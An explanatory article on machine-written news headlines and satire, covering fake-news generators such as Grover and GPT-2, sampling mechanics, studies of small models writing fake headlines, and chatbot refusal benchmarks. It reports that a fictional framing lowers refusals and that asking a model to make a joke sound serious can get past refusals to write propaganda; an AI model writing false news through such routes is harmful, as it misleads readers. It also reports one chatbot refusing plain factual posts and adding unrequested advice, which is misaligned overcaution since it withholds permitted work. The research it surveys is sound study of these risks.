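# Machine-written news headlines and satire, and their effect on the credibility of news on social media

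## What are machine-made headlines, and why did they cause alarm?

A machine-made headline is a news headline, or an imitation of one, written by a computer program. The program is nearly always a language model, which is software that learns from a large body of text to predict the next piece of text, and writes by repeating such predictions. Some machine-made headlines accompany accurate stories. Others report things that never happened, either as a joke or to deceive, and the difference between the two is small. The satirical newspaper The Onion once published the headline "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder". Replacing "God" with "Bob Dylan" produces a headline that a serious newspaper could print.

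The pair comes from West and Horvitz's *Reverse-Engineering Satire* (2019), a study of an online game whose players try to remove the joke from Onion headlines with as few changes as possible. Neither diagnosis is real. The Onion's headline is harmless because nobody could believe it, but the edited one would be a false report about a real man's health. Even without any editing, players consistently took 8% of The Onion's headlines for serious news (one was "Baltimore looking for safer city to host Super Bowl parade") and 10% of serious headlines for satire.

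A headline is the short line above a news story from which readers learn what happened or decide whether to read on. Satirical news, as West and Horvitz describe it, copies the format of mainstream journalism to ridicule people, groups or society. The writer of a satirical headline wants readers to recognise that it is invented, whereas the writer of a fabricated headline wants them to believe it. A false statement that a model produces without being asked for one is usually called a hallucination. Misinformation is false or misleading content of any kind, and it counts as disinformation when somebody spreads it to deceive. The category can therefore change with the person sharing the headline. Someone who invents a celebrity's death and posts it is spreading disinformation, while a fan who believes the story and shares it is spreading misinformation. An Onion headline becomes misinformation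 once somebody reposts it as fact.

### Four origins of a false headline

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) described how someone who wants to deceive readers might give a model a headline, such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", and have it write the article. They identified two goals behind the false news that people were already writing by hand, advertising income and propaganda, and expected machine-written false news to serve both.

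Satirists may also ask a language model for a made-up headline, and their request differs from a deceiver's only in how they intend to use it. In *Context-Driven Satirical News Generation*, Zachary Horvitz, Do and Littman adapted language models to write satirical headlines and regularly got ones that people found funny.

Machine-made headlines can be false even when nobody intends them to be. An editor or a phone's software might ask a model to summarize a true story in one line, and the model might write that police charged a man when they had only questioned him. This kind of error is called hallucination. It poses a problem that outright invention does not, because the false line carries the authority of the true story and its publisher.

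Some publishers do not care whether their headlines are true. Content farms, sites run for advertising money or influence, need pages in bulk, and a model supplies them cheaply. Janelle Shane noted this use early in *Fun with a fake news generator* (2019), a post on her blog AI Weirdness, where she pointed out that a site trying to climb the search rankings by publishing many unique articles can make do with nonsense. The owner of such a site earns the same whether its headlines are true, stale, garbled or invented.

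These cases need different remedies. A more accurate model would fix the bad summary but would only give the deceiver a better tool. A rule against deception would not cover the phone maker and might discourage the satirist. Readers see only a line of text and often cannot tell which of the four produced it.

### What a social feed takes away

In a newspaper or on its website, readers see a headline in context. The masthead names the publisher, and the layout separates news from opinion and advertising. A reader who sees the headline about a bipolar God among a dozen other absurd ones will soon realise that the paper is satirical. A social feed, the ranked stream that shows news, jokes, adverts and personal posts in the same format, keeps the headline but removes most of this context.

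The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that social media and video networks had overtaken both television and news organisations' own sites and apps as sources of news. The lead over those sites and apps is narrow, 54% to 51% according to eMarketer's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach*.

People often can't name the outlet behind a story they reached through social media. For *'I Saw the News on Facebook'*, Kalogeropoulos and Newman (2017) tracked the browsing of a British panel for four weeks and asked people, 10 to 48 hours after they had read a story, which outlet had published it. Readers who had come from elsewhere on the outlet's own site answered correctly 81% of the time, compared with 47% of those who came from social media and 37% of those who came from a search engine. But when the outlet was their main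 source of news, 80% answered correctly even if they had come through social media, and Kalogeropoulos and Newman suspected that a weak tie to the outlet mattered more than the platform. The study covered only desktop users who had clicked through to the story, where the masthead appeared at the top of the page. People who only read the headline in their feed see less of the outlet's branding, so they probably remember the source less often.

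Most people who share a link do not click on it first. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020, estimated that people had not opened around 75% of the links they forwarded. They shared politically extreme content without clicking more often than moderate content. Some may have read the story another way, but many must have seen only the headline and the blurb under it.

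For a few months, X, formerly Twitter, stopped showing the headlines of linked articles. The Associated Press, in *X removes article headlines in latest platform update* (2023), reported that X had begun to show only an article's lead image and a link, a change that its owner, Elon Musk, said would improve the look of posts. A user named Armand Domalewski quickly showed that people could now put their own words in place of a real article's headline, without needing a language model. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, he jokingly posted "Elon Musk endorses Joe Biden for re-election" with a picture of Musk smiling and a genuine Fortune.com link, which led to an article about Musk's plan to remove headlines. Fortune (2024) reported in January that X had started to show headlines again.

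### From comic generators to the scare of 2019

Early headline generators were a hobby, and much of their appeal was how bad they were. In *Auto-Generating Clickbait With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Eidnes (2015) trained a neural network on about two million headlines from BuzzFeed, Upworthy and similar sites to predict the next word from the words before it. After 40,000 headlines the output was gibberish, but after a few days it included "Romney Camp: 'I Think You Are A Bad President'", a line that appeared nowhere in the training data. Eidnes put the results on a website, Click-o-Tron, which published a new article every 20 minutes under invented bylines such as Flodrice Golpo. Engadget's *You'll never believe what neural networks can do now* (2015) treated the site as a joke about the clickbait trade. The International Business Times' *Artificial intelligence creates clickbait news website*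 reported that one of its headlines had the band One Direction dying in a fire. That headline was funny on Click-o-Tron, but in a social media feed it would have been a false report of several deaths.

Three years later, machine-written headlines had hardly improved. For *CNN headlines, according to a neural net*, published on AI Weirdness, Shane trained a small network on 8,438 CNN Business headlines, and it produced lines like "Amazon is Recalling 1 Trillion Jobs".

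The mood changed in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), trained only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue almost any opening, including that of a news story, for a page or more. OpenAI decided not to release it, listing misleading news articles first among the misuses it feared, followed by impersonation and the automated production of fake social media posts. It released a much smaller version instead, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

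The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up, and thought the release strategy could have been much better whether or not withholding the model was right. It was also unclear how long OpenAI could keep others from having such a model. Outsiders began rebuilding GPT-2, and one of them, Connor Leahy, announced on Twitter that he had succeeded and planned to publish his version, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

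In May 2019 Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built a model much like what OpenAI had worried about, in order to study it. The model, Grover, had the same architecture as GPT-2 but was trained only on news, 120 gigabytes from the 5,000 sites that Google News indexed. The training data labelled each article's site, date, authors, headline and body, so a user could supply some of these and have Grover write any of the others. In one example, the user gives a site, a date and an anti-vaccine headline. Grover writes the body, makes up an author, and then replaces the headline with a more realistic one.

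Zellers and colleagues then asked paid online workers to rate several kinds of articles, 100 of each. The workers rated Grover's imitations of reputable news lower than the real articles, but when Grover rewrote propaganda, its average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. The score reflected whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the gain is mainly one of style. Still, deceivers often lack a convincing style, and Grover was a cheap way to produce one, at about $10,000 for the data and $25,000 to train the largest version.

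Grover's developers came to nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI about secrecy. After learning from 5,000 samples of Grover's output, the best other detectors could tell its articles from human ones with 73% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Grover itself, converted into a detector, reached 92%. If the best generator is also the best detector, keeping generators private withholds the best tool for detecting fake articles.

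This argument is weaker for headlines. Generators like Grover usually discard the least likely words at each step because those words tend to produce nonsense, whereas human writers often use unlikely words. Suppose the program keeps only the words that make up the top 96% of probability. Zellers and colleagues' formula puts the chance that a human text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words) stays inside that range throughout at 0.96 to the power *n*. For an article of 300 tokens, the chance is about one in 200,000, so a text that stays inside the range looks suspicious. For a headline of ten tokens, it is about two in three, so the detector has almost no evidence to use. The 92% figure applies to whole articles, which people on social media often never open.

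OpenAI continued what it called a staged release of GPT-2. Its report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that this left time between versions to weigh risks and benefits. OpenAI released a model with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full one in November. The evidence it gathered was mixed. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had first picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next size down scored 6.72, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to publish. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that it could not know of every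 threat. Most people had only the weaker versions for nine months, which was a short trial, and OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as such text grew more coherent.

Hobbyists also played with Grover's public demonstration. *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* (2019) presents a sober Grover article in which British scientists advise against vaccination, and another in which Donald Trump confesses to winning his election by necromancy. Sober articles came easily from Grover, but absurd ones were harder to get. More than 100 attempts yielded only a couple of decent stories about John F. Kennedy's resurrection as a robot.

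That did not last long. At the end of 2020, Shane gave GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, a list of that year's stranger real headlines and had it continue the list. The results in AI Weirdness' *When Killer Orchids Attack* included "Swarming bears are given deadly slingshots by Russian hunters" and a report of a ten-foot penguin in the Solomon Islands. She could not decide whether they were attempts at realistic news or just silly. Today's far more capable models write a fluent headline and the article beneath it on the first request, in the style of any newspaper the user names. GPT-2 generally took a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes described fires burning under water.

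## How does a language model write a headline?

A language model writes a headline the way it writes anything else, one token at a time. At each step, the software running the model feeds it the user's request and whatever part of the headline already exists. The model returns a score for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of perhaps 50,000 to 250,000 entries. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and starts again. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit.

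The scores come from training. At each position in the training text, the training software computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.7 gives a penalty of about 0.36, and a probability of 0.005 gives about 5.3. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. After training on millions of pages, the model gives high scores to tokens that often follow a given run of words.

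### From scores to words

Suppose that a headline so far reads "Local man elected" and that only four words could come next. The model gives "mayor" a score of 4, "chairman" 3, "pope" 1 and "toaster" −1. (The example is invented, and a real model would also score every other token in its vocabulary.) The software converts each score with this formula:

probability = exp(score / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(score / *T*) over all the candidates

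Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. When *T* is 1, the value for "mayor" is exp(4), or 54.6, out of a total of 77.8, so its probability is 70%.

| Next word | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mayor | 4 | 88% | 70% | 52% |
| chairman | 3 | 12% | 26% | 32% |
| pope | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12% |
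| toaster | −1 | 0.004% | 0.5% | 4% |

Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between the scores. "Mayor" is 148 times as likely as "toaster" at a temperature of 1 but 12 times as likely at 2. At temperatures near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely word, and at very high temperatures the probability of each of the four words approaches 25%.

Absurd headlines therefore become more common as the temperature rises. The man becomes pope or a toaster in about one in 25 headlines at a temperature of 1, and one in six at 2. A headline also takes several draws, and any of them can produce a silly word. If each of ten draws had this same mix of two sensible words and two silly ones, the chance of at least one silly word would be about 2% at a temperature of 0.5, 33% at 1 and 82% at 2. Some draws in real headlines are more constrained, since hardly anything but "of" fits after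 "in the wake". A silly word also changes what is likely to follow. Once the text reads "Local man elected pope", the model scores the next tokens as continuations of that line, and "by mistake" becomes plausible. One unlikely draw can therefore lead to a coherent joke or a coherent false report.

A full vocabulary makes the problem worse. Suppose the example also included a thousand words that fit even less well than "toaster", each with a score of −3. Each would be unlikely alone, but together they would take 39% of the probability at a temperature of 1 and 94% at 2, and the output would turn into gibberish instead of comedy. Most software therefore trims the list before drawing a word, as Grover did. It often uses a "top-p" of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely words that together make up at least 90% of the probability. In the four-word example at a temperature of 1, "mayor" and "chairman"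 hold 96%, so top-p removes "pope" and "toaster". At 2 they hold only 84%, so it keeps "pope" as well.

Models that always take the most likely word tend to repeat phrases and whole sentences. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) proposed staying close to the most likely word but dividing the score of any token already used by about 1.2. If the headline began "Mayor stunned as local man elected", the score of "mayor" would fall from 4 to 3.3 and its probability from 70% to 55%. Headline generators need a similar penalty. *Automatic Generation of Factual News Headlines in Finnish* (Koppatz, Alnajjar and colleagues, 2022) added one to stop its program from writing that Niinistö, then Finland's president, had met Niinistö. Setting the penalty too high made the grammar worse, because Finnish word endings also have to recur.

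### Why nothing checks the truth

None of these steps checks whether the headline is true. "Mayor" scores highest because towns elect mayors, whether or not any local man has won an election. Training doesn't check for truth either. The penalty depends only on which token came next in the text, so a false sentence on a web page counts as much as a true one.

Likely text is still often true. Keskar and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Sydney, Melbourne and other cities, so software that draws at random will sometimes pick a wrong answer. A low temperature makes this less likely, but it doesn't help with a headline about this morning's council meeting, because the training text has no record of the meeting.

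Contradictory claims can also come from the same sources. Keskar and colleagues used their model to rank the sources in its training data by how likely each was to contain a given sentence. Reddit's science forum ranked in the top three for both "Global warming is a lie" and "Global warming is a real phenomenon". They explained that competing claims often appear in the same contexts and that the model could not distinguish which was true. Companies now train their chatbots further, partly to reward correct answers. This makes true statements score higher but does not add a step that checks the finished headline.

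Headlines suit this process particularly well because they are short, which gives a model less room to contradict itself than a full article does. They also use many stock phrases. *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (McCutcheon and Brogly, 2025) prints twelve believable fake headlines as examples, and four of them contain the word "amid". Readers do not expect a headline to supply evidence. One of the twelve, "Federal Investigation Uncovers Widespread Corruption in Multibillion-Dollar Renewable Energy Project", names no agency, company or place, so it would be hard to check.

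### Steering the output

Temperature only spreads or concentrates the probability that the scores imply, but the text before the headline changes the scores themselves. Salesforce built an early model, CTRL, around this idea and published it in September 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2. CTRL had 1.63 billion parameters, and each of its training documents began with a label showing where the text came from. For one large collection of web pages, the label was the page's address. The address of a news story often includes the outlet, the date, the section and a few words of the headline. CTRL learned how these relate to the text of the page, so a user could make up an address and CTRL would write a page to match.

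Keskar and colleagues gave the language model CTRL an invented CNN web address with a date in September 2007 and the words "us-president-meets-british-pm". CTRL wrote a report of George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair in Downing Street. When they changed the year to 2014, the leaders became Barack Obama and David Cameron, and with 2018 the page began "Trump and May meet for first time". CTRL did not check its facts. Blair had left office in June 2007, and Trump and Theresa May had first met in January 2017. The outlet in the address also affected the story. The words "star-spotted" in a CNN address produced a story about astronomers, but in the address of an entertainment site they produced one about Winona Ryder out with friends in Manhattan.

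Developers have trained chatbots on requests and suitable responses, so a user can now ask for a headline in the style of a given paper without such codes. In the example of the local man, an instruction to write satire might raise the score of "pope" to 3 and "toaster" to 2, while lowering "mayor" to 2 and "chairman" to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model would then choose "pope" 53% of the time. An instruction can favour the unlikely words that suit a joke, whereas a high temperature makes every unlikely word more common, including useless ones. Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. When Shane gave GPT-3 a list of strange real headlines, the most likely continuation was another strange headline.

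Fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of texts, makes such a change permanent. Koppatz and colleagues first trained a Finnish model on general text, including about 3.8 million articles from the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* and the tabloid *Ilta-Sanomat*. They then trained it on articles cut to their first 448 tokens, each followed by a special marker and the article's real headline. The model learned to follow the marker with a headline for the text before it.

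Koppatz and colleagues also found that drawing words at random worked badly, because a headline for a real story must not contain anything that is not in the story. They used beam search instead, which keeps several partial headlines in play and picks the one whose token probabilities have the highest product. Each extra token multiplies that product by a number below 1, so the method favours short, safe and rather dull headlines, and its alternatives often differ by a single word. They therefore had to add corrections for length and variety. Even with the article in the prompt, a model can still write a headline that the story does not support.

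Retrieval supplies the missing news. The software searches the web or an archive and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the score of "mayor" can depend on a report of an actual election. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) studied how often models agree to write articles about false claims. They found that checking the claims against retrieved sources reduced this by up to 53%, though the benefit varied widely by language and region, which they attributed to unequal access to good sources. The model still writes by the same process, and it will write a fluent headline from a false page as readily as from a true one.

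### Fake headlines from small models

McCutcheon and Brogly wanted to know whether small models that anyone can download would write fake headlines, and what the results would look like. On a desktop computer, they ran 14 models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Phi, SmolLM, Mistral, Granite and Olmo families. They set the temperature between 0.6 and 0.8 and top-p at 0.9, so the four-word example above would nearly always end in "mayor" or "chairman".

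Each model received six prompts, three for poor fakes, such as an "over-the-top" headline, and three for convincing ones, such as a headline that "could be mistaken for real news". The models wrote 1,000 headlines of each kind, with a mean length of 12.8 words. The poor fakes included "Local Politician Spotted Draining Lizard's Blood in Secret Ritual!", and the convincing ones included "Government Seeks Billions in Tax Increases Amid Economic Recovery Worries". When the prompt did not specify a subject, the models repeatedly wrote about scientists, breakthroughs, quantum technology and aliens.

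The paper reports 24,000 headlines in its summary but 28,000 in its results. The larger figure matches fourteen models writing 2,000 headlines each, and McCutcheon also gives it in *Large-Scale News Headline Quality Analysis*, the master's thesis that includes the study. The smaller figure probably leaves out the two Gemma models, which kept repeating the same headlines and which McCutcheon and Brogly dropped from their analysis.

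McCutcheon and Brogly counted only 19 refusals by the models in 28,000 requests. Fifteen were responses to prompts for poor fakes and four to prompts for convincing ones. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters accounted for ten of the 19. A standing instruction told every model that it was writing fictional headlines, which made refusal less likely. The count also relied on a search for phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss refusals worded differently. Even allowing for both points, refusals would still be a small fraction of the requests. Someone trying to deceive readers could easily use the same fictional framing.

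McCutcheon and Brogly then ran the headlines through two classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. One was a version of DistilBERT, a compact language model, and the other was a "bagging" classifier, which combines the predictions of many simpler models. Their team had trained both on 57.5 million headlines and links from 614 news sites, labeled high or low quality according to experts' ratings of the sites. On headlines from the web, DistilBERT matched the site's rating 90.3% of the time and the bagging classifier 88.1%. For the machine-written headlines, the correct label was the kind of prompt that had produced each one. DistilBERT was right 54% to 63% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the headlines, and the bagging classifier 35% to 48%, compared with 50% for guessing.

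Both classifiers tended to choose "low quality". DistilBERT gave that label to 62% of the convincing fakes but put only 14% of the poor fakes in the other category. The bagging classifier's published totals don't match its results for individual models. They imply an accuracy of about 55%, which is still far below 88%.

McCutcheon and Brogly concluded that the headlines did not closely resemble human ones and that software might therefore be able to detect them. But the drop could also have occurred because the classifiers had learned the style of well-rated sites, and a prompt for a "low-quality" headline does not necessarily produce the style of a badly rated one. A small Llama model answered such a prompt with "Local Man Accused of Stealing Million-Dollar Painting from Museum's Parking Garage", which any local paper could run. The test also did not measure how readers react, and they might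 find a headline convincing even if its wording is statistically odd.

The models ran on one GeForce 4090, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers. The fastest took 0.10 seconds per headline on average and the slowest 0.37 seconds, so one card can generate between about 9,800 and 35,700 headlines an hour. By comparison, journalists at the Finnish publisher Sanoma told Koppatz and colleagues that editors often think up dozens of alternative headlines in a day. Convincing fakes took about 9% longer than poor ones (0.206 against 0.189 seconds), but they also had about 12% more words, so plausibility itself added no time.

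### What the leading chatbots refuse

Commercial chatbots refuse more often than these small models, but the rate depends heavily on the company. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in July 2026 by asking them to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. Some prompts just asked for a post, while others cast the model as a news influencer or a campaigner. None mentioned where the claim came from or whether it was true. A model counted as complying if its post kept the claim at full strength or made it worse. Control prompts asked for posts on uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

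| Model | Complied with state claims | Complied with plain facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63% | 98% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% |

Part of Claude Haiku's low score comes from caution about political posts in general. As the right-hand column shows, it also failed to write a straightforward post for three in ten plain facts, often because it added unrequested advice about journalism. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but in 35% of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful. A separate program judged all the responses and agreed with human judges 92% of the time.

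Results for ChatGPT differ in other tests from 2026. Modi (2026) found that ChatGPT and Claude resisted every type of request for health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. Sood (2026), in *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles*, reported an investigation in which ChatGPT was the easiest of the big chatbots to manipulate into writing fake news. The difference in subject may explain much of the conflict. False claims about vaccines or cancer cures are old and well documented, so a model can recognise them from its training, but it may be unable to distinguish a false claim about last week's news from a real event missing from its training data.

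Whether a model will write a false news story also depends on the language of the request and the place the story is about. Khan and colleagues asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to write articles on 440 false claims in eight languages. Both models complied least in English and were more cautious about claims concerning the United States. Llama complied with more than 97% of the requests in Nepali, whichever region the claim concerned. Llama Guard 3, a filter meant to catch harmful requests before they reach the model, flagged 43% of the English requests but only 9% of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

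Chatbots also repeat false news when nobody has asked them to invent any. Euronews (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found false claims in about a third of the answers from ten popular chatbots. The chatbots had become more likely than a year earlier to answer when they lacked the information, instead of declining. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots in January 2026 at more than 28%. In August, NewsGuard's researchers and NPR asked the main chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", but advised more caution about the AI summaries in some search engines. A chatbot that answers such questions well may still fail to turn down a request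 to write false news.

All the writing tests used claims already in circulation, so a chatbot had some chance of recognising them. It would have no such chance with a new, ordinary falsehood, such as a council vote that never took place. Anyone whose request is refused can also switch to a small model. McCutcheon and Brogly ran models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a single graphics card. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, Mistral's models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters complied with 88% to 91% of the requests. More than 60% of their responses made the claim worse, and one added that somebody was "turning deadly pathogens into weapons".

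## Can a language model write satire?

A satirical headline has to read like news while reporting something no newspaper could mean seriously. Few people can write one on request. West and Horvitz note that The Onion accepts only 16 of the roughly 600 headlines its writers propose each week, and that the writers write the story only if the headline is funny by itself. Removing a joke is much easier than inventing one, and West and Horvitz used this difference to find out which words make a headline funny.

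### How a satirical headline works

In their online game, Unfun.me, a player edits an Onion headline to pass as serious news. Other players then move a slider between 0% and 100% to show how strongly they believe that the new version came from a serious outlet. The first player's reward follows this formula:

reward = √(seriousness × similarity)

Seriousness is the average of the other players' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity is 1 minus the number of word changes divided by the length of the longer version. Turning "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" into "Bob Dylan diagnosed with bipolar disorder" takes two changes, replacing "God" with "Bob" and inserting "Dylan". The longer version has six words, so the similarity is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. If the average rating were 0.9, the reward would be the square root of 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.775, shown in the game as 775 points out of 1,000.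 Replacing "God" with just "Dylan" would take one change in five words and earn 849 points for the same rating. An unchanged headline scores close to zero because raters don't believe it, and a convincing headline that shares no words with the original also scores close to zero because its similarity is so low.

Each rater also judged a second headline whose origin West and Horvitz knew, and earned more for putting a high probability on that headline's correct origin. Since the raters could not tell which of the two headlines affected their pay, their best strategy was to give their true opinion of both.

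Players produced 2,801 edited versions of 1,191 Onion headlines. A third of the versions differed from the original by a single word, and 57% by no more than two. At least two people rated 1,806 of them. For 36% of these, most raters thought the headline was serious news. For 32%, most thought it was satire, and for the rest they split evenly. Changing two words made a headline more likely to pass as serious than changing one, but further changes added little, and some headlines were so absurd that even heavy rewriting failed.

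West and Horvitz then looked at 254 successful edits in which the player had replaced exactly one phrase. That phrase was a noun phrase in 89% of the edits, although only 59% of the phrases in Onion headlines are noun phrases. Players also replaced the last phrase far more often than they would have by choosing at random. In "BP ready to resume oil spilling", the joke disappears when "spilling" becomes "drilling". West and Horvitz call such an ending a "micro-punchline".

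The usual mechanism, in their account, is a false analogy. The writer compares two things that share a property but are opposed in some way that matters to people. God and Bob Dylan, for example, are both unpredictable. In a man, unpredictability might lead to a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, but believers count it among God's perfections, so a headline giving God that diagnosis makes no sense. The reader sees only the headline about God and has to work out the comparison. Among the 254 pairs, the most common opposition was between high and low stature (68%), followed by good and bad intentions (25%). Life and death accounted for 9%, as in the cancer victim "given second chance at death", and obscenity for only 7%. Some pairs used more than one opposition.

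West and Horvitz wrote that false analogy explains an "overwhelming fraction" of the 254 pairs and a large fraction of Onion headlines in general, but they did not count how often it occurs. The sample probably favours the pattern, because it contains only headlines that players could make serious by swapping one phrase, and jokes built on a substitution are the easiest to undo that way. Still, the pattern is definite enough to use for writing new headlines. To make fun of Pepsi, West and Horvitz chose a more highly regarded drink, Bordeaux wine, wrote a plausible headline about a good grape harvest, and replaced the wine with Pepsi to get "2018 Pepsi vintage benefits from outstanding high-fructose corn harvest".

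### Taking the joke out

A player who did well at Unfun.me had in effect written a fabricated headline. Some of the edited headlines are harmless or even true, such as "Tiger Woods announces return to golf", but whether they were true did not affect a player's score. The Onion's archive, from which West and Horvitz took 9,159 headlines, therefore holds thousands of invented events that could often pass as news with a word or two changed.

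Language models can make this edit better than the game's players. In *Getting Serious about Humor*, Zachary Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave several models a short description of the task and some of the players' best edits as examples. They also had the models turn serious versions back into satire. American university students then labelled 100 headlines from each source as real news, satire or neither, and said how funny the satire was. Three students judged each headline, and the majority decided.

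| Source of the headlines | Rated real news | Rated funny |
|---|---|---|
| News sites | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, joke removed | 51% | 3% |
| GPT-4, joke removed | 49% | 3% |
| Human players, joke removed | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5, joke added | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-4, joke added | 10% | 10% |
| The Onion | 4% | 24% |

Students mistook about half of the two GPT models' serious versions of satirical headlines for real news, compared with a third of the players' versions. The comparison is a little unfair to the players, who were rewarded for changing as few words as possible. They changed 2.9 words on average, against 3.8 for GPT-4 and 4.5 for GPT-3.5. The models did much worse than The Onion when they turned serious headlines into satire, and GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5.

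One method in the study suggests why language models can remove jokes easily. It used RoBERTa, an older language model, to find the words in an Onion headline that were least likely in context and replace them with the most likely ones. Students rated 30% of the results real, about the same share as for the human players' headlines, although more of RoBERTa's were incoherent. A joke often depends on an improbable word, and language models mainly learn which words are probable. Horvitz, Chen and colleagues suspected that this training also explains why the models struggled to write jokes.

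They also noticed a gap in GPT-4's safeguards. It often refused to write jokes on offensive topics but readily edited offensive jokes into inoffensive text. They worried that someone could collect pairs of original jokes and edited versions and use them to train a model to write offensive jokes. The gap may matter for false news too. A chatbot that refuses to write propaganda might well agree to make a joke sound serious, since that request mentions neither deception nor news.

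### Putting the joke in

Some early systems followed rules. *When a Computer Cracks a Joke* (Alnajjar and Hämäläinen, 2021) described a program that reversed the Unfun.me edit by replacing one word of a real headline. It first listed words that often appear in the same grammatical position on the web and dropped the abstract ones, because concrete words are easier to picture. It then scored the rest on how concrete they were, whether they sounded like the original word, how far their meaning was from it, and how closely they related to unflattering words about the headline's target. For a headline about the "Paris climate deal", the program cut 58 replacements for "climate" to 34 and favoured words such as "cash", "meal" and "drug". A person who had edited the same headline chose "marijuana".

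The program wrote a headline about a van heist in which thieves "steal millions in cereal". Raters found its headlines at least slightly funny 36% of the time, compared with 56% for human edits of the same headlines. It wrote three versions of each, and the best was about as funny as the human edit, but identifying the best one required the raters' scores.

The program drew on general associations with the headline's target, not on the news story behind it. Horvitz, Do and Littman had already tried giving a model that background in 2020. For each of 15,199 Onion headlines, their software took the names from the article's first sentence and fetched CNN stories from the same week and Wikipedia paragraphs about those names. They took a model already trained to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles and trained it further to produce the Onion headline from this background.

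Online workers then judged 750 headlines from each system. They found 9.4% of the best context-based model's headlines funny, against 38.2% of The Onion's. A GPT-2 model trained on Onion headlines without context reached 6.9%, even though it started from the first two words of a real Onion headline. Another GPT-2 model, trained only on ordinary news headlines, reached 2.4%. Its lower score suggests that people weren't just laughing at clumsy machine writing, since it would then have done about as well as the others. The benefit of context is less certain, since it comes to about 19 headlines in 750.

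The researchers also submitted some of the output to the Brown Noser, a satirical student newspaper at Brown University, which accepted "God Unveils New Line of Sex" and "U.S. Asks Pugs If They Can Do Anything". The newspaper's writers rated the second at least as high as 73% of human submissions, though the researchers had chosen what to send in.

The less successful headlines are more worrying. The model often reversed what its background text said, which works as a joke in "God admits he's not the creator". But from news stories of April 2020 it wrote "trump doubles down on prescription drug that can cause coronavirus", and in another headline the World Health Organization unveiled a plan to cover up the virus. From a text about damage to tuna after an oil spill, it wrote that scientists had discovered that oil spills have natural causes. Nobody had asked the model for disinformation,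 but a reader who saw any of these headlines in a social feed could take it for a serious report.

Larger models made special training unnecessary. In 2022 the humorist Simon Rich, through a friend at OpenAI, asked an unreleased model for jokes. According to Artdaily's *If Artificial Intelligence is coming for comedy writers, Simon Rich is ready*, he published a series of its fake Onion headlines in Time and wrote that he didn't think he could top them. Nikcevic (2024) quotes several in *As an aspiring screenwriter, AI comedy is good but not good enough*, including "Experts Warn that War in Ukraine Could Become Even More Boring". In another, the budget of a Batman film swells because the director insists on using the real Batman. Both end with the punchline, as West and Horvitz would predict.

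The essayist Sam Kriss also admired an early GPT model for its accidental deadpan. Longreads quotes his favourites among the newspaper headlines it generated, including "Spiders Are Getting Smarter, and So, So Loud".

Both writers presumably printed the best of what they got. That would be fair, because professional satirists also throw away most of their ideas, but it means that much of the skill is in choosing. If each of a model's headlines has a one in ten chance of being funny, roughly the rate in both studies by Zachary Horvitz and his colleagues, a batch of 20 will contain at least one funny headline 88% of the time. A model can produce that batch in seconds. Vice made a similar point about Botnik, a project for writing comedy with predictive text, when it found the project's successes hard to imagine without people with the specialized skill of its co-founder Bob Mankoff, a former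 cartoon editor of The New Yorker.

### ChatGPT against The Onion

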